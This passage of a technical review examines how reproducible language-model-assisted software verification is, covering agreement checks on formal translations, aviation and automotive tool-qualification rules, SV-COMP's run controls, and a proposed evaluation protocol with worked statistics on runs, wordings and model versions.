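Amrollahi and colleagues tested whether equivalence was still informative by using a separate, much smaller language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. After repair, this model classified the back-translation as unrelated or contradictory to the original for 9% to 24% of the rules that passed and 14% to 45% of those that failed. Passing is therefore a useful sign, but the model's comparison is unreliable on legal text, and some of the failing groups were very small.

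Dai and colleagues tested voting and round trips on the same tasks and judged the specifications using tests and deliberately faulty programs. They found a correct specification among the initial attempts for only 39.2% of the HumanEval+ tasks, yet voting accepted a specification for 73.3% of the tasks and the round trip for 64.6%. By this estimate, none of the initial attempts was correct for at least 47% of the tasks where voting accepted a specification and at least 39% of those where the round trip did.

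Their own method has the model write each specification in two artificial notations that divide the same logic into different parts. It accepts a specification only if a solver proves a pair equivalent. Accepted specifications were more often correct, but the method accepted one for only 29.8% of tasks and used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

### Repeatability, time and unanswered cases

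Requiring agreement has two opposite effects on repeatability. Suppose that a model reads a statement correctly 90% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 10%, and that each attempt is independent. The table shows how often two runs would differ.

| Rule | Opposite readings | One reading, one abstention |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 18% | 0% |
| Majority of three | 5.4% | 0% |
| All three must agree | 0.15% | 39% |

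Requiring unanimity almost eliminates contradictory readings, but the service would often answer on one run and abstain on another for the same statement. A majority vote gives the same result more often, although it accepts more wrong readings. If the models consistently misread a statement in the same way, the service would repeat the mistake under all three rules.

The repeatability of Amazon's verdicts in practice is unknown. An and colleagues ran every pair three times to allow for variation between model outputs, but they published only the combined totals, which don't show whether the service approved the same answers each time. The repeats also used the same text, so they don't test the effect of rewording, which paraphrase studies measure.

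Replay is much easier because the numbered policy stays fixed and each "valid" verdict comes with its translation and supporting rules. An auditor who saves these can recheck the logic with a solver, without calling a language model.

The three translations take an average of 5 to 15 seconds per exchange and add to the cost of model calls. When the service abstains, a person or the chatbot has to deal with the unanswered case. Within five rounds of rewriting, the chatbot turned only 24.6% of answers with ambiguous translations into approved ones, compared with 68.8% of those first judged "satisfiable". An and colleagues found that correcting the policy's variables worked better than rewriting for ambiguous cases.

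Disagreement can also reveal a requirement that needs rewriting. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalise each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. For 12 of them, a solver found that the formulas differed in meaning. For one requirement, they disagreed on whether a permitted temperature range included its limits of 33°C and 40°C. The model then used these boundary cases to rewrite the requirements, after which all five formulas agreed for each one. The model could have chosen the wrong boundary, so the system returns the rewritten requirement to the user for review.

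## What certification standards and verification competitions require

Companies that build aircraft, cars and industrial controls have to convince an outside assessor, who examines the tools as well as the results, that their software is safe. DO-178C is the standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 covers software tools. ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles, and IEC 61508 to electronic safety systems in general.

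Dantas and colleagues argue that all three standards require a verification tool to give the same output for the same input, because a certificate is meaningful only if the tool can reproce it on demand. They conclude that a pipeline whose language model may write a different repair, invariant or specification each time can't qualify unless its designers add constraints. They cite no clause of any standard to support this, and the standards allow more use of language models than they suggest.

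### Does a tool have to repeat itself?

DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. A hosted language model would not meet this definition even at temperature 0.

However, the US Federal Aviation Administration rejected the literal reading as too restrictive in Order 8110.49 (2003), which explained how to apply DO-178B. The order allowed a tool's output to vary as long as every variation was correct under a suitable check. In the counting loop, the invariants "y = 2x and x ≤ n" and "y = 2x and y ≤ 2n" differ, but both pass the three checks. A model that sometimes writes only "y = 2x" wouldn't meet the order's condition by itself. But the checker rejects that invariant, so the model and checker together never deliver a bad one, although they may deliver none.

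The condition also applied only to tools that need qualification, and many tools don't.

### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a team must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. A program that generates flight code therefore needs qualification unless engineers review and test the code as thoroughly as code written by hand.

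The work needed to qualify a tool depends on what the tool could get wrong and on the software's level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. There are five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
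| Miss an error, when the team relies on the tool to skip other steps too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other steps skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Under ISO 26262, the confidence a team needs in a tool depends on whether a malfunction could introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected, and on how likely the team is to prevent or catch the malfunction.

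| Could a malfunction affect safety? | Confidence that the team would prevent or catch it | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Needed |
| Yes | Lower | TCL3 | Needed, with the strictest methods |

IEC 61508 distinguishes tools that can introduce errors into the running program from tools that can only fail to detect them. If evidence about a tool that can introduce errors is unavailable, the team can instead control the effects of the tool's faults.

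Neither grading scheme in the tables depends on repeatability. ISO 26262 does require a team to record each tool's version, configuration and environment, but customers of a hosted model often have only part of this information.

### Qualifying the checker instead of the model

These rules suggest a reply to Dantas and colleagues. If a qualified checker examines everything the model writes, the checker verifies the model's output, so the model itself doesn't need qualification. They make the distinction behind this reply in their own survey when they discuss ESBMC, contrasting a verification tool, which needs qualification under DO-330, with a development aid whose outputs engineers check independently.

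Checking the model's output works well for proofs and invariants. An invariant never becomes part of the aircraft's software, and a bad one fails the checks, so in ISO 26262 terms the team has a high chance of catching the model's errors. Later changes to the model don't affect the evidence either, because the team saves the invariant and can rerun the checker on it. Rerunning the check can fail if the checker or program changes, but conventional tools have the same problem.

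The proof checker is also more suitable to qualify than the language model. A checker whose proofs replace some of the testing of level A software needs TQL-4, while a tool that writes such software without anyone verifying its output needs the stricter TQL-1. A language model probably could not meet TQL-1. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that a neural network has no design that an assessor could trace from requirements to source code, because its behaviour comes from training and numerical weights.

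The team still needs a qualified checker, and research tools are seldom ready for qualification. According to Dantas and colleagues, qualifying ESBMC would require a document stating what the tool should do, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults and strict control over which version developers use. Each new release that changes its capabilities might have to be qualified again. They suggest freezing one version for certified projects and continuing research on another, as the makers of the analyser Astrée and the compiler GNAT Pro have done. A proof assistant's small kernel should be easier to qualify than a large SMT solver, though an assessor would also have to consider the software that translates the program and its specification into the kernel's language.

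If the model can edit the program or theorem statement, it may produce a valid proof of something else, as happened with some of the Java methods in *Spec-Harness*, the study by Misu and colleagues. A team therefore has to compare the program or statement with a protected copy, as Lean's comparator does, and treat that comparison as part of the checker.

A patch written by a model becomes part of the aircraft's software, but a checker confirms only the properties in the specification. That is why both patches to the counting loop passed although they left x with different values. The model can stay unqualified if the team puts the patch through every review and test that DO-178C requires of human-written code. If the team skips some of those steps because the model wrote the patch and ESBMC passed it, the argument for leaving the model unqualified no longer holds for the properties that ESBMC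 didn't check.

### Specifications still need a reviewer

The reply fails when the model writes the specification. If the model writes y ≥ n instead of y = 2n, even a perfect checker will verify the program only against the weaker claim. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

In aviation, DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, requires a review or analysis to show that a formal statement is a conservative version of the informal requirement, meaning at least as strict. If the requirement is to double n, the specification y = 2n passes, but y ≥ n fails because it allows other outputs. The rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the formula. People make these mistakes too, as the human-written properties in the SpecVerify comparison showed.

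A model could draft specifications without tool qualification, but the assurance would come entirely from the review. Agreement between several translations might help the reviewer. ISO 26262 does not give a number for a "high" chance of detection, so a company that wanted to replace the reviewer with a check for agreement would have to persuade its assessor that the check catches enough errors.

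If a team regenerates a specification, it has to review it again, because the new version may mean something different. It is therefore sensible to generate specifications once, review them, and store them like any other approved requirement. The team can still regenerate proofs as often as it likes.

### What aviation regulators have proposed

DO-330 also limits what a team may change after qualifying a tool. According to Zietsman's summary, a team can reuse an unchanged tool in an unchanged environment. If only the environment changes, the team must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the effects and repeat the affected parts of the qualification. A team could not follow these rules if a provider updated its model without notice, so version variation is at least as serious an obstacle to qualifying a hosted model as run-to-run variation.

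Regulators' recent work on AI mostly concerns AI systems that themselves need approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out ways to show that AI in aviation is trustworthy, and the standards body EUROCAE is preparing a separate standard, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. As Zietsman describes them, both deal with such systems, for which the link between requirements and behaviour is statistical. Zietsman's paper mainly promotes a framework for documents that govern AI systems, so it is only a secondary guide to these proposals. Zietsman mentions no special rule for a model that helps engineers write proofs about conventional software. Until regulators adopt one, the best guide is the ordinary question of whether anyone verifies the tool's output.

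### How SV-COMP controls its runs

Certification applies to one company's use of a tool, whereas the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) has to make results comparable across dozens of tools from different research groups. The 2026 competition had 36,402 tasks on C programs and 1,731 on Java programs, according to Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*.

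Each team puts its tool on Zenodo, a public research archive that gives the exact version a permanent identifier (DOI). The licence must let anybody run the tool and publish the results. The organisers archive the tasks, results, witnesses and benchmarking software in the same way. Each verifier run gets 15 GB of memory, four processing units and 15 minutes of processor time, and all runs use the same type of machine.

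Teams must also choose one set of parameters for the whole competition. SV-COMP's 2024 *Call for Participation* forbids tools from using a program's name or category to adjust their settings, and allows the organisers to rename variables so that tools can't recognise individual tasks. Renaming variables resembles the rewording experiments because a tool should give the same verdict after the change.

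The organisers run the tools inside BenchExec, a program that isolates each run and measures its resources. Wendler, Beyer and Löwe (2026) give two examples in *Reliable Benchmarking* of why isolation matters. One competitor's start script cleaned up by stopping every process called z3, which could also have stopped solvers in other runs on the same machine. Another tool started ten seconds late on some machines because of files left in a home directory, and its developers hadn't noticed.

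Even with these controls, results can change on other hardware. Minutes of an April 2025 meeting of the SV-COMP community describe a rerun of that year's competition on a Hungarian cluster. About 38,000 of the 495,828 results (7.74%) had a different verdict. Roughly half of the differences came from known problems, such as missing software packages, and nearly all the rest from resource limits. The medals stayed the same for tools without known problems. Conventional verifiers, too, can therefore give different outputs for the same input when the environment differs.

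### Witnesses that other tools validate

In most SV-COMP categories, a tool that finds a bug must supply a violation witness, which describes an execution that reaches the bug. For many kinds of task, a tool that reports that a program is correct must supply a correctness witness, which can contain loop invariants. For the counting loop, the witness could contain "y = 2x and x ≤ n". Separate programs called validators then check the witness, and the tool scores only if at least one validator confirms it.

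Beyer and Strejček report that validators get 90 seconds for a violation witness and five minutes for a correctness witness. The limit for correctness witnesses was 15 minutes until 2026. The organisers shortened it to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task.

The scoring also discourages guessing. A tool gains 2 points for a confirmed proof and loses 32 for a wrong one, while it gains 1 point for a confirmed bug and loses 16 for a false alarm. If a tool declares programs correct and is right with probability p, its average score, ignoring witnesses, is 2p − 32(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds 32/34, or 94.1%. The threshold for reporting bugs is the same. A language model that gave verdicts without proofs would need to be right at least that often to avoid a negative score.

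A witness is a saved artefact, and validating it is a form of replay. The arrangement is the same as pairing an unqualified model with a trusted checker, but it avoids the problem of specifications because the organisers supply the property. However, SV-COMP 2026 had no correctness witnesses for tasks in its array, floating-point and memory-safety categories, so a tool's claim of correctness counted in those categories if it matched the expected answer. Validation of correctness witnesses was optional for termination and for some properties of concurrent programs, and SV-COMP plans to make it mandatory from 2027.

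### Can a competing tool call a remote model?

In practice, a verifier that calls a language model on a provider's server almost certainly can't compete in SV-COMP, although neither the 2026 submission rules nor the 2024 call for participation explicitly bans it. SV-COMP's *Submission* page requires the archive to contain all necessary libraries and external tools, apart from standard Ubuntu packages, and a model on a provider's server can't meet that requirement. Wendler and colleagues also list disabled network access among the features that a benchmarking container needs, though BenchExec has a setting to change this.

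The rules allow language models in principle, since a team must label its tool "ai" if it uses one. The model would have to fit in the archive and run within the ordinary limits. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB for its weights alone, more than the 15 GB a run may use. A smaller or compressed model could fit, but if it kept all four processing units busy, it would use up its 15 minutes of processor time in less than four minutes. The models behind the strongest results in proof writing far exceed these limits.

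SV-COMP's tasks and their expected answers are public, so a model could have learned them in training. At the April 2025 meeting, the community decided that teams with AI-based tools must supply all training data and scripts, and that such tools would run unranked unless the jury agreed otherwise. No team could supply the training data of Claude or GPT. The 2026 submission page includes the label but not the data requirement, so it is unclear how strictly the organisers apply the decision. The participants also discussed tests for memorisation, such as negating the condition that a program must satisfy. This should usually reverse the verdict, but a model that had memorised the answer might still give the original one.

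VerifyThis, a competition in which people submit finished solutions to verification challenges, allows AI tools as long as entrants name them. Its judges assess the solution, so they don't need to run the model again. SV-COMP measures what a tool can do automatically, so someone must be able to run the whole tool later.

Once a provider withdraws a hosted model, no one can rerun a study that used it. Researchers can still archive the specifications, proofs or witnesses with the exact version of the checker, so that others can confirm each verified result. But others can't confirm the model's success rate, so researchers have to measure it with enough runs while the model is still available.

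## An evaluation design that would measure the variation

None of the experiments described so far varied all four of the run, the wording, the model version and the environment on the same verification tasks, so nobody can yet say which matters most. A study that did so would need both a replay test of saved artefacts and a regeneration test under changed conditions.

The protocol below is our synthesis, but it builds on published advice. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025, last revised June 2026) sets out what researchers should record, save and repeat. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) re-examined seven claims and assumptions from an evaluation of eight models and found that only one remained strongly supported.

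| Part of the protocol | Origin |
|---|---|
| Record the model version, settings and date; publish prompts; save outputs | Baltes and colleagues |
| Repeat the runs, report their spread and justify their number | Baltes and colleagues |
| Include an open model | Baltes and colleagues |
| Test whether conclusions survive resampling and other reasonable analyses | Sarkar |
| Separate replay from regeneration | Our synthesis |
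| Compare generated specifications by logical equivalence | Our synthesis, based on the formalisation studies above |
| Vary four factors on the same tasks, split the variance and plan the number of runs | Our synthesis, using standard statistics |

### What to record and save

Baltes and colleagues distinguish requirements from recommendations. A paper must state the exact model version, the date of the runs and every setting the researchers chose that affects the output. It should also give any fingerprint or checksum that identifies the configuration and list the settings left at their defaults, because a provider can change a default later. Researchers must publish their prompts and, if a program fills in part of a prompt, show which parts are fixed and which vary. They should also save the model's full responses and, for an agent, every tool call with its result. For an agent that repairs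 Dafny proofs, this record would include each failed attempt and Dafny's output.

For verification, we would also record the versions of the checker, solver and libraries, the time and memory limits, and how long each check took. A proof that passed in 58 seconds under a 60-second limit is much more likely to fail on a slower machine than one that took two seconds.

The guidelines also recommend an open model as a baseline, meaning one whose trained weights anyone can download. A team that has the weights can run the same model years later and choose the GPU and batch size. Open models often perform worse than the best commercial ones, so their results can't replace the commercial model's, but they can help diagnose a failed replication. If a later team reproduces the original results with the open model but not with the commercial one, its copy of the experiment probably works, and the commercial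 model has probably changed.

### The replay test

The replay test uses a machine that has never run the project. The researchers install the recorded versions of the checker and its libraries, run every saved artefact under the original limits and compare the verdicts with the published ones. They also compare each specification or theorem statement with a protected copy, so that a proof of a different claim doesn't count. Every verdict should be the same at this stage. A mismatch usually means that a file is missing, nobody recorded a setting, or the new machine is slower.

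Next, they replace the checker, the solver, and the library with newer versions, one at a time where the software allows it. For verifiers that use an SMT solver, they can also shuffle and rename the parts of each query, as Zhou and colleagues did in the Mariposa experiments. A proof that passes in its original form but fails in a third of the altered forms may fail with the next solver release.

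Each result needs to be classified as verified, refuted or rejected, undecided, or unable to run. When mathematicians replayed the November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some checkers stopped at a step limit or couldn't read part of the proof, and neither problem was evidence against the proof.

The test needs no calls to a language model, so researchers can replay every artefact. If all of 500 artefacts keep their verdicts, a failure rate above 0.6% is unlikely, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is only about 5% (0.994^500). This calculation assumes that artefacts fail independently, but proofs from one project often use the same library facts and break together, so the true rate could be higher.

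### The regeneration test

In the regeneration test, the researchers choose a baseline, such as the newer model version with the original wording on the usual server, and run it several times on every task. They then change one factor at a time:

- *Wording*: two rewordings of each requirement, which an expert has checked for changes of meaning.
- *Version*: an earlier dated snapshot of the same model.
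- *Environment*: another type of GPU for an open model. For a hosted model, it may be possible to change only the checker's side, such as its time limit.

The repeated baseline runs are the control for all of these changes, as repeats of the original wording are in a paraphrase experiment.

A different time limit sometimes requires new model runs too. If the model writes one proof and stops, researchers can check the saved proof under both limits. But many systems send the checker's errors back to the model. In those systems, the extra timeouts under a shorter limit change the model's next prompt and everything that follows.

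Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Suppose the newer model handles both wordings of a requirement, while the older one handles only the original. If researchers start with the newer model and the original wording, changing only the wording or only the model version makes no difference. The failure appears only when the older model receives the new wording, so they need to run some combinations as well. They should also mix the conditions over the same days. If all the runs with one wording take place in March and all the runs with the other in April, an unannounced model update could look like an effect of wording.

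The study should report four measures for each condition:

- the success rate, with its Wilson interval;
- the share of tasks solved in every run, which is pass^k with k equal to the number of runs;
- the agreement of verdicts, meaning the share of pairs of runs on the same task that give the same verdict;
- where the model writes specifications, the share of pairs that are logically equivalent and the share equivalent to a reference specification.

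If a task succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten pairs of runs agree, so its agreement is 60%. The specification measures are necessary because verdicts can agree when specifications don't. The next table uses the earlier requirement that y end up as twice n. It assumes that the model always supplies an invariant strong enough for its own specification, so every run ends in "verified".

| Specifications from five runs | Verdicts that agree | Equivalent pairs | Equivalent to the reference |
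|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2n five times | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| y = 2n three times, y ≥ n twice | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| y ≥ n five times | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows why a study needs a reference as well as a comparison between runs. The reference can be wrong, as one was in the paraphrase experiments, so a person should read a sample of the mismatches. Pairs that are too hard for the solver to compare belong in a separate category, because counting them as different would exaggerate the variation.

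### Splitting the variance

After the runs, the researchers can estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. The invented example below gives the true chance of success for four tasks under two model versions and two wordings, A and B.

| Task | Older version, A | Older version, B | Newer version, A | Newer version, B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
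| 2 | 80% | 40% | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The overall average is 0.5, so the variance of a single result, with the task and conditions chosen at random, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It has four parts:

- *Task*: the task averages are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Their squared distances from 0.5 average 0.145.
- *Wording*: each wording is 0.2 from the average on task 2 and 0.1 on task 3. The squares, averaged over all four tasks, give (0.04 + 0.01)/4 = 0.0125.
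- *Version*: each version is 0.1 from the average on tasks 2 and 3, which gives (0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.005.
- *Run*: a result with success probability p has variance p(1 − p) even when nothing changes. Averaged over all 16 entries, this is 0.0875.

The parts add up to 0.25. Differences between tasks account for 58% of the variance, run-to-run variation for 35%, wording for 5% and version for 2%. In this example, changing the version has the same effect under both wordings. When the effect differs between wordings, as it often does in real data, the calculation has a further part for combinations of factors. Researchers can calculate a part for environment in the same way.

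In a real study, researchers don't know the true chances of success, only results such as three successes in five runs. If two wordings each have a 50% chance of success, luck alone will give them different numbers of successes in five runs each about three times out of four. Researchers have to estimate the variation due to luck and subtract it from the observed variation between wordings. For an observed success rate f in R runs, the estimate is f(1 − f)/(R − 1), or 0.06 for three successes in five. The correction requires at least two runs in every condition.

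Two versions are also too few to predict how a third will behave. A study can report the difference between the two, but it can't treat them as a random sample of future updates.

The same figures show why more runs can't replace more tasks. Suppose a large benchmark has the same mixture as the four tasks, and each task in the study gets one randomly chosen wording and one randomly chosen version. The standard error measures how far the study's success rate is likely to be from the rate on the whole benchmark.

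| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, four runs each | 400 | 4.3 points |
| 400 tasks, one run each | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs, wordings and versions | Unlimited | 3.8 points |

Repeating the same 100 tasks can't reduce the standard error below √(0.145/100), or 3.8 percentage points, because the variance of 0.145 between tasks remains. But running 400 tasks once each can't show whether any particular task would succeed again, so a study of reproducibility needs both many tasks and repeated runs.

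Baltes and colleagues recommend that researchers justify the number of repeats. They can calculate in advance how many they need to detect a difference of a given size, or add runs until the average settles. Sarkar tried to measure when results settled but made two mistakes. Sarkar's test compared the average so far with the average of all the runs, so after the last run it compared a number with itself and always passed. The documentation also described the tolerance as a percentage of the average, while the program treated it as a fixed amount. Depending on which tolerance is used, 50 or 80 of 98 cases had settled before their last run. A stopping rule therefore needs an exact definition, and a few extra runs afterwards would show whether the average had settled.

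### How many runs are enough

To claim with 95% confidence that a model succeeds on a particular task at least 95% of the time, an engineer needs 59 successes in a row. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59 (4.85%). Claiming a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row. If one run fails, the 95% claim requires 93 runs instead of 59. Published studies commonly use five runs, and five successes in five runs support a claim of only about 55%.

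Few studies could afford 59 runs of every task. At $13.65 per run, the average cost of Claude Opus 4.5 on VeruSAGE-Bench, 59 runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $80,500. The results would also give false assurance about some tasks, because if all 100 had a true success rate of exactly 95%, about five would still pass every run. It makes more sense to run such long series only on a few tasks whose proofs a team expects to regenerate often.

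A full regeneration test costs about the same. With 100 tasks, five runs, three wordings, two versions and two environments, it needs 100 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 6,000 runs, or about $82,000 at the same price. Simpler tasks cost far less. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 cost about $0.038 for each loop invariant their system found, so 6,000 such runs would cost around $230. Failed runs could raise that somewhat, but researchers studying small loops could still afford the full design.

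For expensive tasks, a reduced design would need 840 runs and cost about $11,500. Three wordings, two versions and two environments make 12 conditions: the baseline, four that change one thing and seven that change more than one.

| Stage | Tasks | Conditions | Runs per task and condition | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the baseline | 100 | 1 | 3 | 300 |
| Change one thing | 100 | 4 | 1 | 400 |
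| Combine changes | 20, chosen at random | 7 | 1 | 140 |

The reduced design is mainly less precise. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications for Python issues, two identical runs gave different results on 27% of tasks. At that rate, the difference in success rate between the two versions on these 100 tasks would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in the reduced design and about 2 in the full design. For a steadier system, whose runs differ on 6% of tasks, the margins would be about 4 points and 1 point.

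With the reduced design, researchers also can't tell a consistent failure from an occasional one. If a task succeeds in all three baseline runs and fails once with the older version, the older version may fail on it every time or only sometimes. The researchers could rerun only the tasks whose results changed, but they should report the first results separately. Some of the changes will be due to chance, so some results will change back in the rerun whether or not the changed condition had an effect. One run per changed condition is also too few for the variance calculation above, and 20 tasks are enough to detect only large combined effects.

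### Whether the conclusions survive

Sarkar's study, which did not involve verification, shows how much can go wrong after the runs are complete. Sarkar asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in written prompts, repeated each prompt several times, and measured how much the lists overlapped. Average overlap ranged from 39% for the least consistent model to 96% for the most consistent.

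Sarkar used bootstrapping to test whether the ranking depended on the choice of prompts. A program drew a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, then scored and ranked every model on that set. It repeated this 10,000 times. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the usable draws, and the next one kept its place in 86%. The top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The evaluation could therefore identify the worst model but not the best. One reason is that the top model had usable results for only three prompts, while the runner-up had 22.

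The results also depended on the choice of analysis. Sarkar had tested some prompts in more than one batch of runs and had to decide which results to keep. Two reasonable rules for doing this gave different figures for four of the eight models. The share of cases in which a model returned the same items every time was 27.6% under one rule and 20.5% under the other.

An earlier version of the study also concluded that models from two companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew that conclusion after finding that the software cut off any answer that took longer than 60 seconds. That limit is the most likely reason the models seemed inaccessible, but nobody can confirm this because the provider has retired them. The provider also retired four of the eight ranked models within ten weeks of the measurements. The audit was possible only because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs.

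These results come from one small study with an unusual task, and Sarkar doesn't claim that they show how often other evaluations fail. But the checks are easy to run and apply directly to verification. The program should draw whole tasks and keep all the results for each task together, because runs on the same task are not independent. If the newer model version scores higher in only 70% of the draws, the study hasn't shown that it is better.

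Before the first run, the researchers should also write down how they will treat duplicates, timeouts and missing results. In a second experiment by Sarkar, 70 of 627 planned outputs were missing. Missing results are rarely random, since a model that fails on a prompt once is more likely to fail on it again, and leaving them out makes the model look better than it is. A verification study could report the success rate twice, once counting missing runs as failures and once excluding them.

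Baltes and colleagues suggest using McNemar's test to compare two versions that each ran once. The test uses only the tasks on which their results differ. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the newer version solves nine that the older one failed and fails three that the older one solved, a gain of six percentage points. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time, so the gain could easily be luck.

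### How current papers compare

Research on loop invariants is a good test of current practice because many groups work on the same problem with similar benchmarks. In the five papers below, the program and the property are held constant, so variation mainly affects the success rate rather than what a verified result means.

Li and colleagues ran their system, LORIS, five times on each of 460 C programs. They counted a program as solved if at least one run succeeded, and by that measure LORIS solved 445 programs with GPT-4.1. Of all 2,300 runs, 93.1% succeeded. They don't report how many programs were solved in all five runs, but based on their totals, the number must be between 361 and 424.

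The choice of measure can change which system looks better. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, LORIS solved 431 programs at least once, while a competing tool, Clause2Inv, solved 408. But Clause2Inv had the higher average success rate, 82.6% against 81.9%. A user would therefore have reason to prefer LORIS only if they could retry.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (King, Koutavas and Kovács, 2025) also reports the standard deviation over five runs. The system verified 99.5% of 150 Java programs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. It failed in about four of 750 attempts, so at least 146 programs succeeded every time. On ten harder programs, the average was 62% and the standard deviation was 10.95 points, or about one program. Even with identical results in every run, a 62% success rate on ten programs would have a Wilson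 interval from 33% to 84%. Adding programs to this harder set would therefore help more than adding runs.

The paper's section on threats to validity states that the results "are not exactly reproducible" and that other models might perform significantly better or worse than o4-mini, the only one tested. The paper also gives the exact versions of OpenJML and the solver Z3.

*LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a single count for each tool in its main comparison. LimICE solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic, and Clause2Inv solved 311. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain that difference of 38 problems. It could more easily explain the difference of 7 between the full tool and a version without two of its components, which solved 342. With a 7-billion-parameter model, LimICE solved 326, but that experiment also added a limit of 50 rounds, so the model wasn't the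 only change.

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues saved five sequences of model output and gave the same sequences to two programs that combine the model's suggestions into an invariant. On 50 nonlinear problems, their own program solved 46 on average after ten rounds and the other solved 36. Since both programs received identical suggestions, neither gained an advantage from luck in the model's output. Other studies could copy this method, but only when the programs don't influence what the model writes next.

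In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Jha and colleagues (2025) solved all 133 problems in an older benchmark with each of three OpenAI reasoning models. They set the temperature to 0 "to ensure deterministic outputs", but this doesn't make outputs deterministic on a hosted service. They report no repeated runs and no threats to validity. The system could make up to five proposals per problem. With o3-mini, the first proposal succeeded on 95 of the 133 problems, so a second run might well need a different number of proposals even if it again solved them all.

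*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) generated up to 50 answers for each of 210 problems and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. In the set-up with the highest final score, GPT-4o solved 57% of the problems with ten answers and 78% with 50. This measure is reasonable for someone who can check 50 candidates automatically, but it is a poor measure of reliability, because a problem the model solves in only 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of counting as solved when 50 answers are generated.

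Unlike many papers, this one names the dated GPT-4o snapshot. The researchers disclose in the threats section that they corrected some malformed answers by hand, and another team might correct them differently. In the best-scoring set-up, 53% of the prompts were too long and produced no answer.

| Study | Repeats | What counts as solved | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Five runs | Success in at least one run; average rate also given | Five |
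| King and colleagues | Five runs | Average rate, with standard deviation | One |
| Fan and colleagues | None reported in the main comparison | Success within the time limit | Three |
| Bharti and colleagues | None reported | Success within five proposals | Three |
| Akhond and colleagues | Up to 50 answers | At least one correct answer | Three, two of them in the main tests |

Five runs is good practice by the standards of the wider field. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks in which 64.0% reported a single pass without controlling for randomness. But none of the five papers reports testing equivalent wordings, testing two snapshots of the same model, or replaying saved invariants under a newer checker. The replay would be the easiest to add, because Li and colleagues have already published their code, benchmarks and evaluation results, and rechecking an invariant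 takes seconds.
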